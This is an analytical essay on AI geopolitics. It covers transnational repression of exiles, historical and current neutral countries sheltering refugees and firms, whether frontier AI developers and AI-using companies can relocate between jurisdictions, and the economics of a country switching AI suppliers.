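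Software can also put names to people who try to stay anonymous. Searching a whole country's photographs for one face produces too many wrong matches, as it does with passports in false names. But if a protest is in London, a government can search only the 200,000 citizens whom its border records show leaving for Britain. At one error per million comparisons, it should expect just 0.2 wrong matches. (Blurred pictures and masks would make the results worse.)

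Writing style can also identify a critic, though less reliably. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested software that tried to pick out the author of an anonymous text from among 100,000 bloggers, and it was right more than 20 per cent of the time. Newer language models can probably do better, but they can also give some protection to exiles who know they need it, by rewriting their articles in a neutral style before publication.

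AI companies can shut off surveillance only while it runs on their computers. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions a system that also ran on models installed locally, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account behind it. A government that controls its own AI would not need a foreign company's permission.

### What host countries have done

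Police protection has helped some exiles. In October 2025 French police moved a Russian campaigner between safe houses until they could arrest the men suspected of plotting to kill him. The same month an American court sentenced two men to 25 years each for a plot to murder an Iranian journalist on behalf of Iran's government. But this protection is expensive and reaches very few people. That December someone assaulted an exiled former adviser to Pakistan's Imran Khan outside his home in Britain, even though Britain has a task force on the problem.

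Prosecutors have also begun to pursue people who only watch and report on exiles. In June 2026 a British court jailed two men for spying on Hong Kong dissidents, according to Euronews' *Two Chinese-British dual nationals jailed in dissident spying case* (2026). In October prosecutors in Milan finished investigating ten suspects, some of whom they accuse of monitoring Chinese dissidents in Italy on the orders of Chinese police. Such cases make it riskier to work as an agent, but the officials who give the orders are usually safe in their own country.

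There is little sign that sanctions on those officials work. The United States sanctioned six Chinese and Hong Kong officials in March 2025. China responded with sanctions of its own, and four months later Hong Kong's police issued their largest batch of warrants yet. The United States also restricted visas for Thai officials who had helped to deport the Uyghurs, yet Thailand sent Bdap to Vietnam later the same year. The pressure may have prevented other cases that nobody knows about. Gorokhovskaia argues that governments don't keep up the pressure for long enough, as happened with Saudi Arabia after Khashoggi's murder.

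Quick publicity has worked better in a few cases. In January 2025, armed men in Nairobi abducted Maria Sarungi Tsehai, a critic of Tanzania's president. Rights groups raised the alarm, and her captors soon let her go. Publicity helps only if someone notices the abduction in time and the captors care about the attention.

In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a statement calling transnational repression a threat to human rights and national security. They promised to get better at detecting it and to help the people it targets. The statement is not binding, and nobody has shown that it made exiles safer. It also did not stop member countries from deporting people to the states they had fled. In 2025 the United States deported two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, and Russia arrested both on arrival.

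## Can neutral countries shelter people and firms from rival blocs?

An exile who fears both AI powers could try to live in a country that belongs to neither bloc. Legal neutrality means staying out of other countries' wars, and it does not oblige a state to admit anyone. To offer real refuge, a country has to be able to refuse when either power demands someone back, and its economy has to withstand that power's retaliation. It now also needs access to AI that neither power can switch off.

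*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) reports that on 13 June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to restrict two of its most capable models to US citizens. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide instead. A country that ran its hospitals on such a model would have had no time to prepare. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days.

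### Four neutral countries and their neighbours

Austria had been neutral for barely a year when the Soviet army crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Its government expected at most 10,000 refugees, but almost 180,000 came, according to *Austria and the Hungarian uprising in 1956* (Wassertheurer, 2016). Austria had drafted its first soldiers only weeks before, yet it warned Moscow that its soldiers would shoot Soviet troops who crossed the border and refused to disarm. It kept the border open even though communist newspapers accused it of breaking its neutrality by letting arms through to the rebels.

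Most of the Hungarian refugees soon left Austria. On 5 November 1956, the day after the main Soviet attack, Austria's interior minister telegraphed UNHCR to ask that other European states take as many as possible. By the end of December 92,950 had moved on, according to Forced Migration Review's *The resettlement of Hungarian refugees in 1956*. Only about 18,000 settled in Austria, although the government thought the economy could absorb 30,000.

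Other countries had been much less generous to earlier refugees. Kecskés (2022), in *A Cold War Humanitarian Action*, notes that more than 70,000 people had been living in European camps since the 1940s. A four-year UN programme for refugees had raised $10.2 million of the $16 million it needed, whereas governments provided the more than $100 million that the Hungarian operation cost. Kecskés, who used formerly secret NATO documents, thinks the Hungarian refugees' value as propaganda mattered more than public sympathy or the demand for labour.

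In 1942, Switzerland could not send refugees on to other countries because the Axis powers and Vichy France surrounded it. That August, as Jews fled deportation from the Netherlands and Belgium, the government ordered border guards to turn back foreigners without visas even if this put their lives in danger. It relaxed the order within weeks, partly because of public criticism.

Historians still dispute how many people Switzerland turned back during the war. An official commission under the historian Jean-François Bergier found that the country admitted 51,129 civilian refugees and documented 24,398 refusals, according to Swissinfo. Fivaz-Silbermann (2019), in *Accueil et refoulement des juifs à la frontière franco-suisse durant la guerre*, searched Swiss and French archives and estimated about 4,000 refusals of Jews in some 23,000 attempts, although many people had assumed that Jews made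 up most of those refused. Klarsfeld (2019), in *La Suisse face au génocide*, puts the number of Jews refused at no more than 3,500. Part of the difference between these estimates and the commission's count comes from the Italian border, where many people the commission counted as civilians were probably Italian soldiers.

Even on the lower count, Switzerland refused more than one attempt in six. Fivaz-Silbermann also found that at least 248 of the Jews it sent back later died in Nazi camps. Refusals were more common where the Swiss feared German retaliation. By her estimate, guards turned back perhaps half of the Jews who came directly from Germany, but fewer than one in ten of those who came from Italy. (Most of the latter came after September 1943, when Germany was losing the war.)

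In June 1945 Moscow asked neutral Sweden to return soldiers under German command who had fled there after Germany surrendered. Lindholm (1992), in *Baltutlämningen och folkrätten*, shows that the Swedish government also offered those who had arrived before the surrender, partly so that Moscow would not raise the matter again. Sweden handed over about 3,000 men, mostly Germans. About 150 came from the Baltic states, which the Soviet Union had annexed, and the public protested when they went on hunger strike. Ministers argued that giving in to the protests would make Sweden look unreliable to Moscow, and a Soviet ship took the Balts away in January 1946.

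The Swedish foreign minister later said that international law had not required any of this. Sweden refused to return more than 30,000 Baltic civilians whom the Soviet Union wanted back. A small country could therefore refuse Stalin's demands, at least for people who had not served in the German forces.

Finland had lost two wars to the Soviet Union and shared a long border with it. Helsingin Sanomat's *Finland repatriated Soviet defectors* describes a Finnish book that counted 153 cases of Soviet citizens trying to defect through Finland between 1945 and 1981. Finland let only 36 people stay or travel on. The book attributes this tough policy to President Urho Kekkonen, who took office in 1956, and not to any secret agreement with Moscow.

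At the end of the 1950s the Soviet bloc accounted for 22 per cent of Finland's trade, according to Time. In 1983 an official told the Associated Press that Finnish building contracts in the Soviet Union, Soviet tourism and cultural exchanges would suffer if Finland became known as an escape route (Mann, in *Finns are in front line*). The head of the aliens office argued that the Refugee Convention protected people persecuted by their government before they left, but not people it would punish for leaving. That summer the violinist Viktoria Mullova, on tour in Finland, took a taxi 280 kilometres to Sweden instead of asking the Finns for asylum.

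Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland were all democracies with a frightening neighbour, so that doesn't explain why Austria sheltered refugees so much better than Finland did. Austria had other countries willing to take the refugees, and a superpower that was pleased to see them arrive. It also received far too many people to send back quietly, whereas Finland dealt with a handful each year. I suspect much of the damage elsewhere came from governments guessing what a powerful neighbour wanted and doing it in advance. Sweden clearly did this in 1945, and Fivaz-Silbermann thinks none of the Swiss refusals was necessary.

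### How a distant power makes banks choose

The United States can pressure countries far from its borders. Ordinary sanctions forbid a country's own citizens and firms to deal with a target. Secondary sanctions also threaten foreigners who deal with the target, even if their own law allows it. They work mainly through banks. A bank in Vienna or Dubai usually needs an account at an American bank to make payments in dollars, and the US government can order the American bank to close it.

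Suppose a bank earns $5 million a year from customers on the American list and $500 million from business that needs dollars. Even a 2 per cent chance of losing the dollar business would cost the bank an expected $10 million a year, so it will drop the customers without any instruction from its own government.

A government that objects to another country's sanctions may not be able to protect its firms from them. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union forbade European companies to obey them, but the French oil company Total left Iran anyway. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* cites this American pressure as a precedent, along with the threats that made allies enforce American chip controls against China.

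The United States used the same dependence on dollars to break Swiss banking secrecy, but with criminal charges and a tax instead of sanctions. A 1934 law had made it a crime for Swiss bankers to reveal their clients' affairs. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS paid $780 million to settle American charges of helping clients evade tax, and the Swiss government agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts. The next year Congress imposed a 30 per cent withholding tax on many American payments to foreign banks that do not report their American clients.

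Wegelin, a Swiss bank founded in 1741, had no American branches. But it moved dollars through an account with UBS in Connecticut, which was enough for American prosecutors to charge it. It pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed. Switzerland had defended banking secrecy for 75 years, but it gave up most of it for foreign clients within about five. This was not much of a loss for freedom, since the secrecy had helped a great many tax evaders.

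Sanctions can make a person's life difficult even in a friendly country. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and American companies such as Amazon and PayPal closed his accounts. An AI power could do the same to a dissident it could not get back.

China has begun to make similar demands of foreign firms. In October 2025 it announced that they would need its permission to export foreign-made products containing even traces of certain Chinese rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics). The following month it suspended the rule for a year. If both powers fully enforced such rules, a company in a neutral country might lose supplies from one by obeying the other.

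### Today's countries in between

Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and India all do business with both likely blocs, but they differ a lot in how they treat people fleeing one of them.

| Country | Whom it admits | Whom it has refused or returned | Whose AI it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Skilled workers and investors, but not refugees | In 2025 it turned away Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist with a bounty on him, although he had a visa | American cloud services; in 2025 its national language model moved from a Meta base to one from Alibaba |
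| United Arab Emirates | Foreign workers, and investors and specialists on ten-year visas | In 2018 the Saudi activist Loujain al-Hathloul was seized there and flown to Saudi Arabia | Mainly American chips and cloud services |
| Switzerland | Refugees under the 1951 Convention, and EU workers | From 2015 to 2020 an agreement let Chinese officials visit to identify Chinese citizens it planned to deport | American cloud services, and a public open-weight model trained on Nvidia chips |
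| India | Tibetans and some other groups, at the government's discretion | In 2018 it deported seven Rohingya men to Myanmar | Mainly American chips and cloud services; it has banned many Chinese apps since 2020 |

Of Switzerland, Singapore and India, only Switzerland has joined the Refugee Convention. Singapore is unusually willing to use AI models from both blocs, but it does not grant asylum. India took in the Dalai Lama in 1959, and about 80,000 Tibetans followed him, but India is China's rival and fought a war with it in 1962. In 2018, when India wanted better relations with China, it told its officials to stay away from the Tibetans' public events.

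All four countries also depend on American chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies, but none of these four, almost free access to advanced chips and limited what most other countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, but a later government could bring it back.

The Emirati AI company G42 had to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. American officials feared that advanced technology would reach China through G42. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

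By February 2024 G42's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president joined G42's board. The two companies also gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements.

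G42 probably made a good bargain, since China could not have sold it comparable chips. But it can no longer easily threaten to switch to Chinese suppliers, so it has less protection if Washington makes further demands. The Emirates still trade heavily with China, which suggests that a country can keep ties with both blocs even when its main AI company cannot.

### What the rivals want from a neutral country

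Rival powers often find neutral countries useful as places to meet, trade and exchange prisoners. For example, American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A neutral country that hosts such talks has some protection, because each side would lose something if the other took it over.

This protection need not extend to refugees. During the Second World War, Germany bought Swiss francs with gold, much of it looted, and sent coal to Italy through Swiss tunnels. Historians disagree about how much these dealings helped keep the German army out of Switzerland, but they did not open the border to Jews. In 1975, while Finland was returning defectors, it hosted the summit at which 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act and promised to respect human rights. East Germans later cited the Final Act when they applied to emigrate, so the summit helped some people,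 but not those who had fled to Finland.

Neutral countries generally have more to gain from sheltering firms than dissidents. Suppose that sheltering someone carries a 2 per cent risk that a bloc will cut off $1 billion of trade, an expected cost of $20 million. A company that brings in $100 million a year in wages and taxes is worth that risk, but a critic who pays $10,000 in tax is not, unless the country cares about the principle. The messaging company Telegram has been based in Dubai since 2017. Its founder, Pavel Durov, had left Russia after a dispute with the security services over users' data. But registering in a neutral country doesn't guarantee protection. China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the AI start-up Manus even though Manus was registered in Singapore.

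Independent courts can partly make up for a dissident's weak bargaining position. If a minister cannot overrule the judges, it is pointless for a bloc to threaten him over a single case, and he can give the courts' independence as his reason for refusing. But sustained pressure can change the law itself, as it did with Swiss banking secrecy.

Middle powers could also protect themselves by sharing computing power. García-Herrero and Dutta propose a shared reserve large enough to keep essential services running if an AI power cuts them off. They claim only that this would make dependence reversible, not that dependence would end. A country with such a reserve could refuse a demand and negotiate instead of giving in within hours.

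Neutral countries could also share refugees. In 1956, 37 countries resettled nearly 180,000 Hungarians between them. If twenty countries each agreed to take five people from a group of 100 dissidents, an AI power that wanted to punish the hosts would have to confront all twenty. The countries would have to agree before the dissidents arrived, because afterwards each government would be tempted to leave them to the others.

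## Can an AI company move out of the country it depends on?

A neutral country may be glad to take in an AI company, but the company would have to move its legal seat (the place where it is registered), its staff, its money and intellectual property, and its compute. A government that wants to keep the company can do so by holding on to just one of these, if the company cannot replace it.

### An easy move that changes little

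Most large American companies register in Delaware, wherever they do business. Until 2022, a Delaware company needed every shareholder's agreement to convert directly into one registered elsewhere, but the state then changed its law to require only a majority. According to Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, Tesla and SpaceX have since moved their registration to Texas, while Dropbox and Pershing Square Capital chose Nevada. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had fallen out with Delaware in January 2024, when a judge there cancelled his Tesla pay package of about $56 billion.

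These moves took a vote and some paperwork. Tesla's headquarters were already in Texas, its factories stayed where they were, and it remained under the same federal tax and export laws. The main change was which state's courts and company law would apply to disputes between its managers and shareholders.

The departures did put pressure on Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from taxing the companies registered there. In March 2025 the state made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with a company's controlling owner. The change pleased the people who decide where companies register but gave small shareholders less protection.

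Moving a company's registration to another country is harder. If a foreign company takes over an American one and the American company's former shareholders end up owning at least 80 per cent of the foreign company, American tax law generally treats the foreign company as American.

### Why a frontier developer probably cannot leave

Redwood Research argues that the companies developing frontier models in the United States probably could not leave, even if they badly wanted to, for example to escape strict safety rules or a government that had begun to punish its critics.

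1. Taking AI chips out of the country is an export, which the government can forbid.
2. A law on emergencies lets the president block payments and other dealings with foreigners.
3. The company could not go secretly. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, and a frontier developer would have to move millions.
4. It could not start again abroad, because the government could make American cloud companies, banks and chip suppliers refuse its business.
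5. Politicians in both parties would want the president to use these powers.

The statutes mostly support the legal steps. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines an export to include "sending or taking" an item out of the country, so a company that ships its own chips to its own building abroad is exporting them. American rules have not generally required a licence to send AI chips to close allies such as Britain, so the Commerce Department might first have to introduce a licence requirement. The Act lets it do this without the public consultation normally required for new regulations, and largely shields such decisions from court review.

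The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies less clearly. The president must declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, and may block only dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A departing company could hardly avoid such dealings, since it would need foreign land, electricity and banks. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs, but Redwood Research argues that a tariff is a tax and so differs from an outright ban.

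An exception in the Act might also help a company take its models abroad. The president may not use the Act to stop the export of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked Donald Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that the parameters of a trained model are information too. The government's best response would be to put large models under ordinary export controls, because the exception does not protect some information that those controls already cover. The Biden administration's short-lived chip rule of January 2025 placed such controls on the largest unpublished models.

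A company that took only its models would still need chips to run them. An Nvidia rack with 72 leading chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and uses about 120 kilowatts. A million chips in these racks would weigh about 19,000 tonnes, enough to fill nearly 150 large cargo planes, and would need about 1.7 gigawatts at their destination, more than most nuclear reactors produce.

The weakest premise is that the government would choose to stop a company from leaving. These laws allow a president to do so but do not require it. Redwood Research imagines a sudden departure that would shock the country, as if the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had announced a move to Canada. But a developer might instead build each new data centre in a friendly country, with official approval every time, until most of its compute was abroad. Redwood Research expects a backlash against that too. Yet the Trump administration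 has encouraged American companies to build very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, so it evidently doesn't regard all building abroad as disloyal. The greater risk for the developer is that it would still need American chips, which a later president could cut off.

A government can also keep a company in the country more easily than it can take the company over, because a president generally needs Congress's consent to seize private property. The government could therefore stop a developer from leaving well before it had the legal power to run the company.

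### Where the chips are and who owns them

Redwood Research found no good estimates of where each frontier company's compute is, but broader data support its assumption that most of it is in the United States. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that 75 per cent of their computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Companies owned about 80 per cent of it, up from 40 per cent in 2019. These shares are rough, because the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and Chinese owners have good reason to be secretive.

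Few countries that host AI chips have their own companies to rent them out. In 2025, Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu counted the regions in which nine large cloud companies offered AI chips. American companies ran 87 of these regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Companies have built a great deal since, but a firm that moves its work to a third country will probably still be renting chips from an American or Chinese company.

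Suppose a Kenyan company rents servers in Frankfurt from an American cloud provider. German law applies to the building, but the provider must also obey American sanctions, and the American government can order it to drop a customer. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can require a provider to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. The chips may also carry licence conditions on who can use them. The provider could cut the Kenyan company off within minutes, as Microsoft did to an Indian oil refiner, while the company might need months to move to another provider.

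The power that owns the technology may choose not to use this control. American export rules have generally treated the remote use of a chip as a service, not an export. Chinese companies have therefore been able to rent Nvidia chips in South-East Asia that they could not legally import. But they could lose that access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted to bring remote use under export controls.

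China's proposed export rules of October 2026 make a similar distinction. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs (connections that let other software use a model). The controls would apply to moving the technology itself. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), this includes sales, licences, changes of control and installing an unpublished restricted model on foreign servers. A Chinese developer could therefore sell access to its models worldwide as long as it remained a Chinese company.

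### Workers that can run in any data centre

Inference Magazine argues the opposite, that AI will give companies more choice of where to operate. An insurer can't move 1,000 claims handlers from London to Dublin in a week, but if AI agents do the same work, it may only have to rent different servers. The magazine compares this to the shipping container, which made it easier for manufacturers to move production abroad. It expects companies to choose places with plenty of compute, cheap electricity and permissive rules, and governments to compete by lowering their standards.

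The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Redwood Research writes about companies that develop frontier models and the magazine mostly about companies that use them.

| What has to move | Developer of frontier models | Company that uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Easy within a country, harder between countries | The same |
| Staff | Hundreds or thousands of specialists | Possibly very few, if AI does most of the work |
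| Money and intellectual property | The government can block both and has a strong reason to | The government has similar powers but usually less reason to use them |
| Compute | Millions of chips | Rented servers in many countries |

The magazine acknowledges that companies also have managers, shareholders and customers who keep them in particular places. A hospital cannot serve its patients from another continent, and a laboratory needs its equipment. Server ownership also matters. If the London insurer moves its agents from one American company's data centre to a Dublin data centre owned by another American company, it gets new local laws but is no less dependent on the United States.

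A company that uses AI models can move more easily than one that develops them, as the Swiss email company Proton has shown. In July 2025 it launched Lumo, a chatbot that runs open-weight models on servers Proton controls. Proton put those servers elsewhere in Europe because the Swiss government had proposed wider surveillance of online services, and Proton said most of its other equipment would follow. It could do this because running models that others have already trained takes far less compute than developing a new one.

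### The company that China called back

Manus also relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, so on this reasoning it should have found it easy to move. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports with little supervision. That summer the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, from the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times, reports that it kept its core technical staff and stopped serving Chinese customers.

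*China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that Manus may have moved because of US rules that largely bar American investment in Chinese AI. The US Treasury was reportedly investigating money that Manus had raised from Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investor. A Singaporean company could also buy advanced Nvidia chips more easily than a Chinese one.

On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for about $2 billion. It promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would close its operations in China. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) dates the first official response to 8 January, when China's commerce ministry announced a review.

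In March China's economic planning commission summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country (The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*). A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter (Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026)).

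On 27 April the commission prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement that gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). By then Manus's investors had received their money and its employees had joined Meta. Meta said the deal was legal. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China's block*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the authorities gave the companies several weeks to reverse the deal and restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state.

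Unwinding Meta's purchase of Manus took about four months. Meta cut off Manus's staff from its internal data systems in early June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, bought Manus back for $2 billion, and it became independent again under its founders on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

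Manus has prospered since. It raised over US$500 million in October, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose title gives the figure in Singapore dollars. Its annualised revenue had reportedly grown from $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million by June. But Manus is also returning to China. In late September it began hiring a team to develop products for the Chinese market, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. Xiao has also registered a new software company in Beijing, 聯合新聞網's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司* reports. According to AsiaOne, Manus has considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a stock market listing in Hong Kong, though not before 2027.

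Registration in Singapore gave Manus little protection because its founders still went to Beijing when officials summoned them, and some of its largest investors had much more business in China to lose. The sale to an American company seems to have bothered the authorities more than the move. They took no public action for five months after Manus announced its move to Singapore, but responded within ten days after Meta announced the purchase. A company that moved to Singapore without selling to an American buyer might have been left alone.

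China has since made such moves harder. Rules in force since 1 July 2026 give it a clear legal basis for reversing completed foreign deals. CNA's *China expands curbs on foreign deals, tech transfer after Meta-Manus block* reports that the rules also prohibit investors from getting round export bans by sending technical staff abroad or arranging training across borders. Gordon expects some Chinese founders to now start their companies abroad instead of moving them later. That would avoid many of these rules, but only if the founders leave before building anything China wants to keep.

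### An agreement to make moving less profitable

Governments that lose companies to each other can also agree to reduce the reward for moving. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If one country charges less, others may collect the difference.

Suppose a company makes $1 billion a year in a country that taxes profits at 25 per cent. Moving those profits to a country with no profit tax would once have saved it $250 million. Under the agreement it would owe $150 million wherever it went, so it would save only $100 million.

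The minimum applies only to groups with revenue of at least €750 million a year, and it exempts pension funds, government bodies and most income from international shipping. It also excludes some profit for companies that have real operations in a country. From 2033 the excluded amount will be 5 per cent of what they spend on staff there plus 5 per cent of the value of their buildings and equipment, and until then the percentages are higher. If the company in the example moved $4 billion of data centres and $200 million of payroll to the tax haven, $210 million of its profit would eventually be exempt from the minimum, and its tax would fall from $150 million to $118.5 million. The agreement therefore does more to discourage moves on paper than moves of data centres.

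The United States never adopted the rules. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied them to American companies. In January 2026 the participating countries gave way and exempted groups with an American parent from most of the system. Any country may still charge these groups 15 per cent on what they earn within its borders, as Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates do. An American AI company would lose the exemption if it moved its legal seat abroad, which gives it another reason to stay.

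The global minimum tax can work without every country's consent, because if a tax haven refuses to join, other countries can collect the tax instead. Countries could design a minimum AI safety standard in the same way, by keeping out models whose developers had not met it. But the American exemption from the tax suggests that an AI power could probably get out of such a standard too.

### Leaving good rules as well as bad ones

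A developer might leave a country because the government wants its help in spying on citizens, or wants to test its models before release. The laws that could stop it from leaving work equally well in both cases. Whether its freedom to leave is a safeguard therefore depends on what it is trying to escape. The same is true of capital flight, which can hurt a government that imposes a fair tax as easily as one that seizes property unjustly.

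Google's departure from Chinese search is a good example of the first kind. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had tried to read human rights activists' email, and that it would no longer censor its search results there. In March it began sending mainland users to its site in Hong Kong. Google kept to its principles by no longer acting as a censor, but its departure put little pressure on the government. Censorship continued, and Google's Chinese rival Baidu took over most of the market.

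Companies have also tried to weaken regulation by threatening to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, though he withdrew the threat within days. To escape the Act, OpenAI would have had to give up its European customers, because the Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based. Redwood Research thinks American regulators can safely ignore threats to relocate because the government could stop the move. A threat may still work on politicians who don't know the government can do this.

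Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, sees a trade-off for governments. Strict rules lose much of their effect if companies can easily operate from the most lenient country, but companies face different rules in each country if every government closes its market to prevent this. Groups of like-minded countries could agree on common rules, though Lancieri expects the high stakes to push governments towards isolation instead.

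The harm from a country's lenient rules can fall mostly on other countries. Suppose safety testing costs a developer $200 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. The tests prevent an expected loss of $50 billion a year. But a small country that waived them might gain $100 million in tax and bear almost none of that loss, so the developer and its host could both profit from a move that made the world much worse off. The host might also find it hard to require the tests later if the developer had become its largest taxpayer.

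A responsible host could require any developer it admits to keep the safety tests it had at home. A company fleeing demands for surveillance would lose little by accepting, but one fleeing the tests would have to look for a less careful host.

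## What does it cost a country to change its AI supplier?

A country can leave an AI power only by no longer buying from it, and the cost depends on how much of the AI stack it has to replace. The stack consists of chips, the data centres that house them, cloud software, models, and the applications that a hospital or tax office uses.

### What ties a country to its supplier

Software is the main obstacle to changing chip suppliers. Most AI programmers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system. Huawei's chips need a different system, so a team that switches has to adapt its code and test it again. Common tools handle much of the difference, but a team that has tuned its code for speed may need months to switch. But the chips a country already owns keep working when the seller stops selling, so the country has several years to find replacements.

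A country that rents its computing does not have that extra time. If a ministry keeps its records in a cloud company's proprietary database, it has to convert them before it can leave, and rebuild the system that controls which officials can open which files. Fees for taking data out are a smaller problem. At 5 cents a gigabyte, removing a million gigabytes costs $50,000, far less than checking that nothing was lost in the move.

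Models that a country has adapted to its own needs are also hard to take along. Suppose a health service has trained a closed American model on its doctors' letters. If it changes supplier, it keeps the letters, but the adapted model stays with the American company. The health service then has to train another model and repeat the tests for dangerous mistakes. Its staff have to learn the new system, and it may still owe money under a multi-year contract.

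The risk to a country's defence can matter more than any of these bills. In 2019 the American ambassador to Germany warned that the United States might share less intelligence if Germany let Huawei build its new mobile network. A country that relies on American protection would have to expect similar warnings if it bought Chinese AI.

García-Herrero and Dutta argue that AI dependence is harder to escape than dependence on the dollar. A state can rewrite its trade contracts in another currency fairly cheaply, but it cannot quickly rebuild the models, cloud services and chips behind its courts and hospitals. They probably understate how hard it is to leave the dollar, since many foreign banks obey American sanctions to keep their access to it. A country also has much less to rebuild if a rival supplier sells a complete replacement.

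### When switching is worth the money

Let *g* be what a country gains each year by switching, *T* the number of years the gain will last and *r* the interest rate. Let *K* be the one-off cost of switching and *D* the losses while the change is under way. Switching pays if

*g* × [1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᵀ] / *r* > *K* + *D*.

A country should change suppliers only if the yearly gains are worth more today than the cost of switching. Suppose it pays $1 billion a year for AI services and a rival would charge $800 million for equally good ones. If the difference lasts ten years and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the saving is worth about $1.54 billion today. New equipment, converted data and retraining would cost $1.2 billion, and running two systems side by side and putting up with delays would cost another $600 million. The total cost of $1.8 billion exceeds the saving, so the country should stay.

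Spread over ten years, $1.8 billion comes to about $233 million a year, and the country's supplier can charge that much more than its rival before the country has a reason to leave.

The country may do better to wait. If $500 million of the cost is for equipment it will have to replace in a few years anyway, switching then costs only $1.3 billion extra. That is less than the saving, provided the rival's offer is still as good.

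The risk of being cut off can also change the answer. Suppose a sudden cut-off would cost the country $5 billion, and the chance of one is 3 per cent a year with the present supplier and 1 per cent with the rival. Switching then saves an expected $100 million a year on top of the $200 million in lower prices. Together these savings are worth about $2.3 billion over ten years, so the country should switch. If both suppliers are equally likely to cut it off, the risk gives it no reason to prefer either.

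A country can also stay with its supplier and keep a reserve of its own computers in case it loses service. If the risk of that is 3 per cent a year and the reserve would reduce the damage from $5 billion to $1 billion, the reserve would save an expected $120 million a year. Ten years of those savings are worth about $930 million today, which is the most the country should pay for the reserve.

Nobody knows the real probability of a cut-off. In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide, although foreign customers had done nothing to provoke it. Good relations with Washington were therefore no protection. But the directive covered only those two models, and Fried recounts in *Who Governs the Machine?* that the government lifted the restrictions within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to give officials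 access to future models before their release. An advisory council to the French government nevertheless called the episode the "kill switch" that people had been warning about.

### Replacing Huawei's equipment

The best-documented case of a country changing its technology supplier concerns telephone networks. In 2020 the United States created a programme to pay small telecoms companies, many of them rural, for removing equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, first put the cost at about $1.8 billion. After Congress let more companies apply, the FCC approved estimates totalling $4.98 billion.

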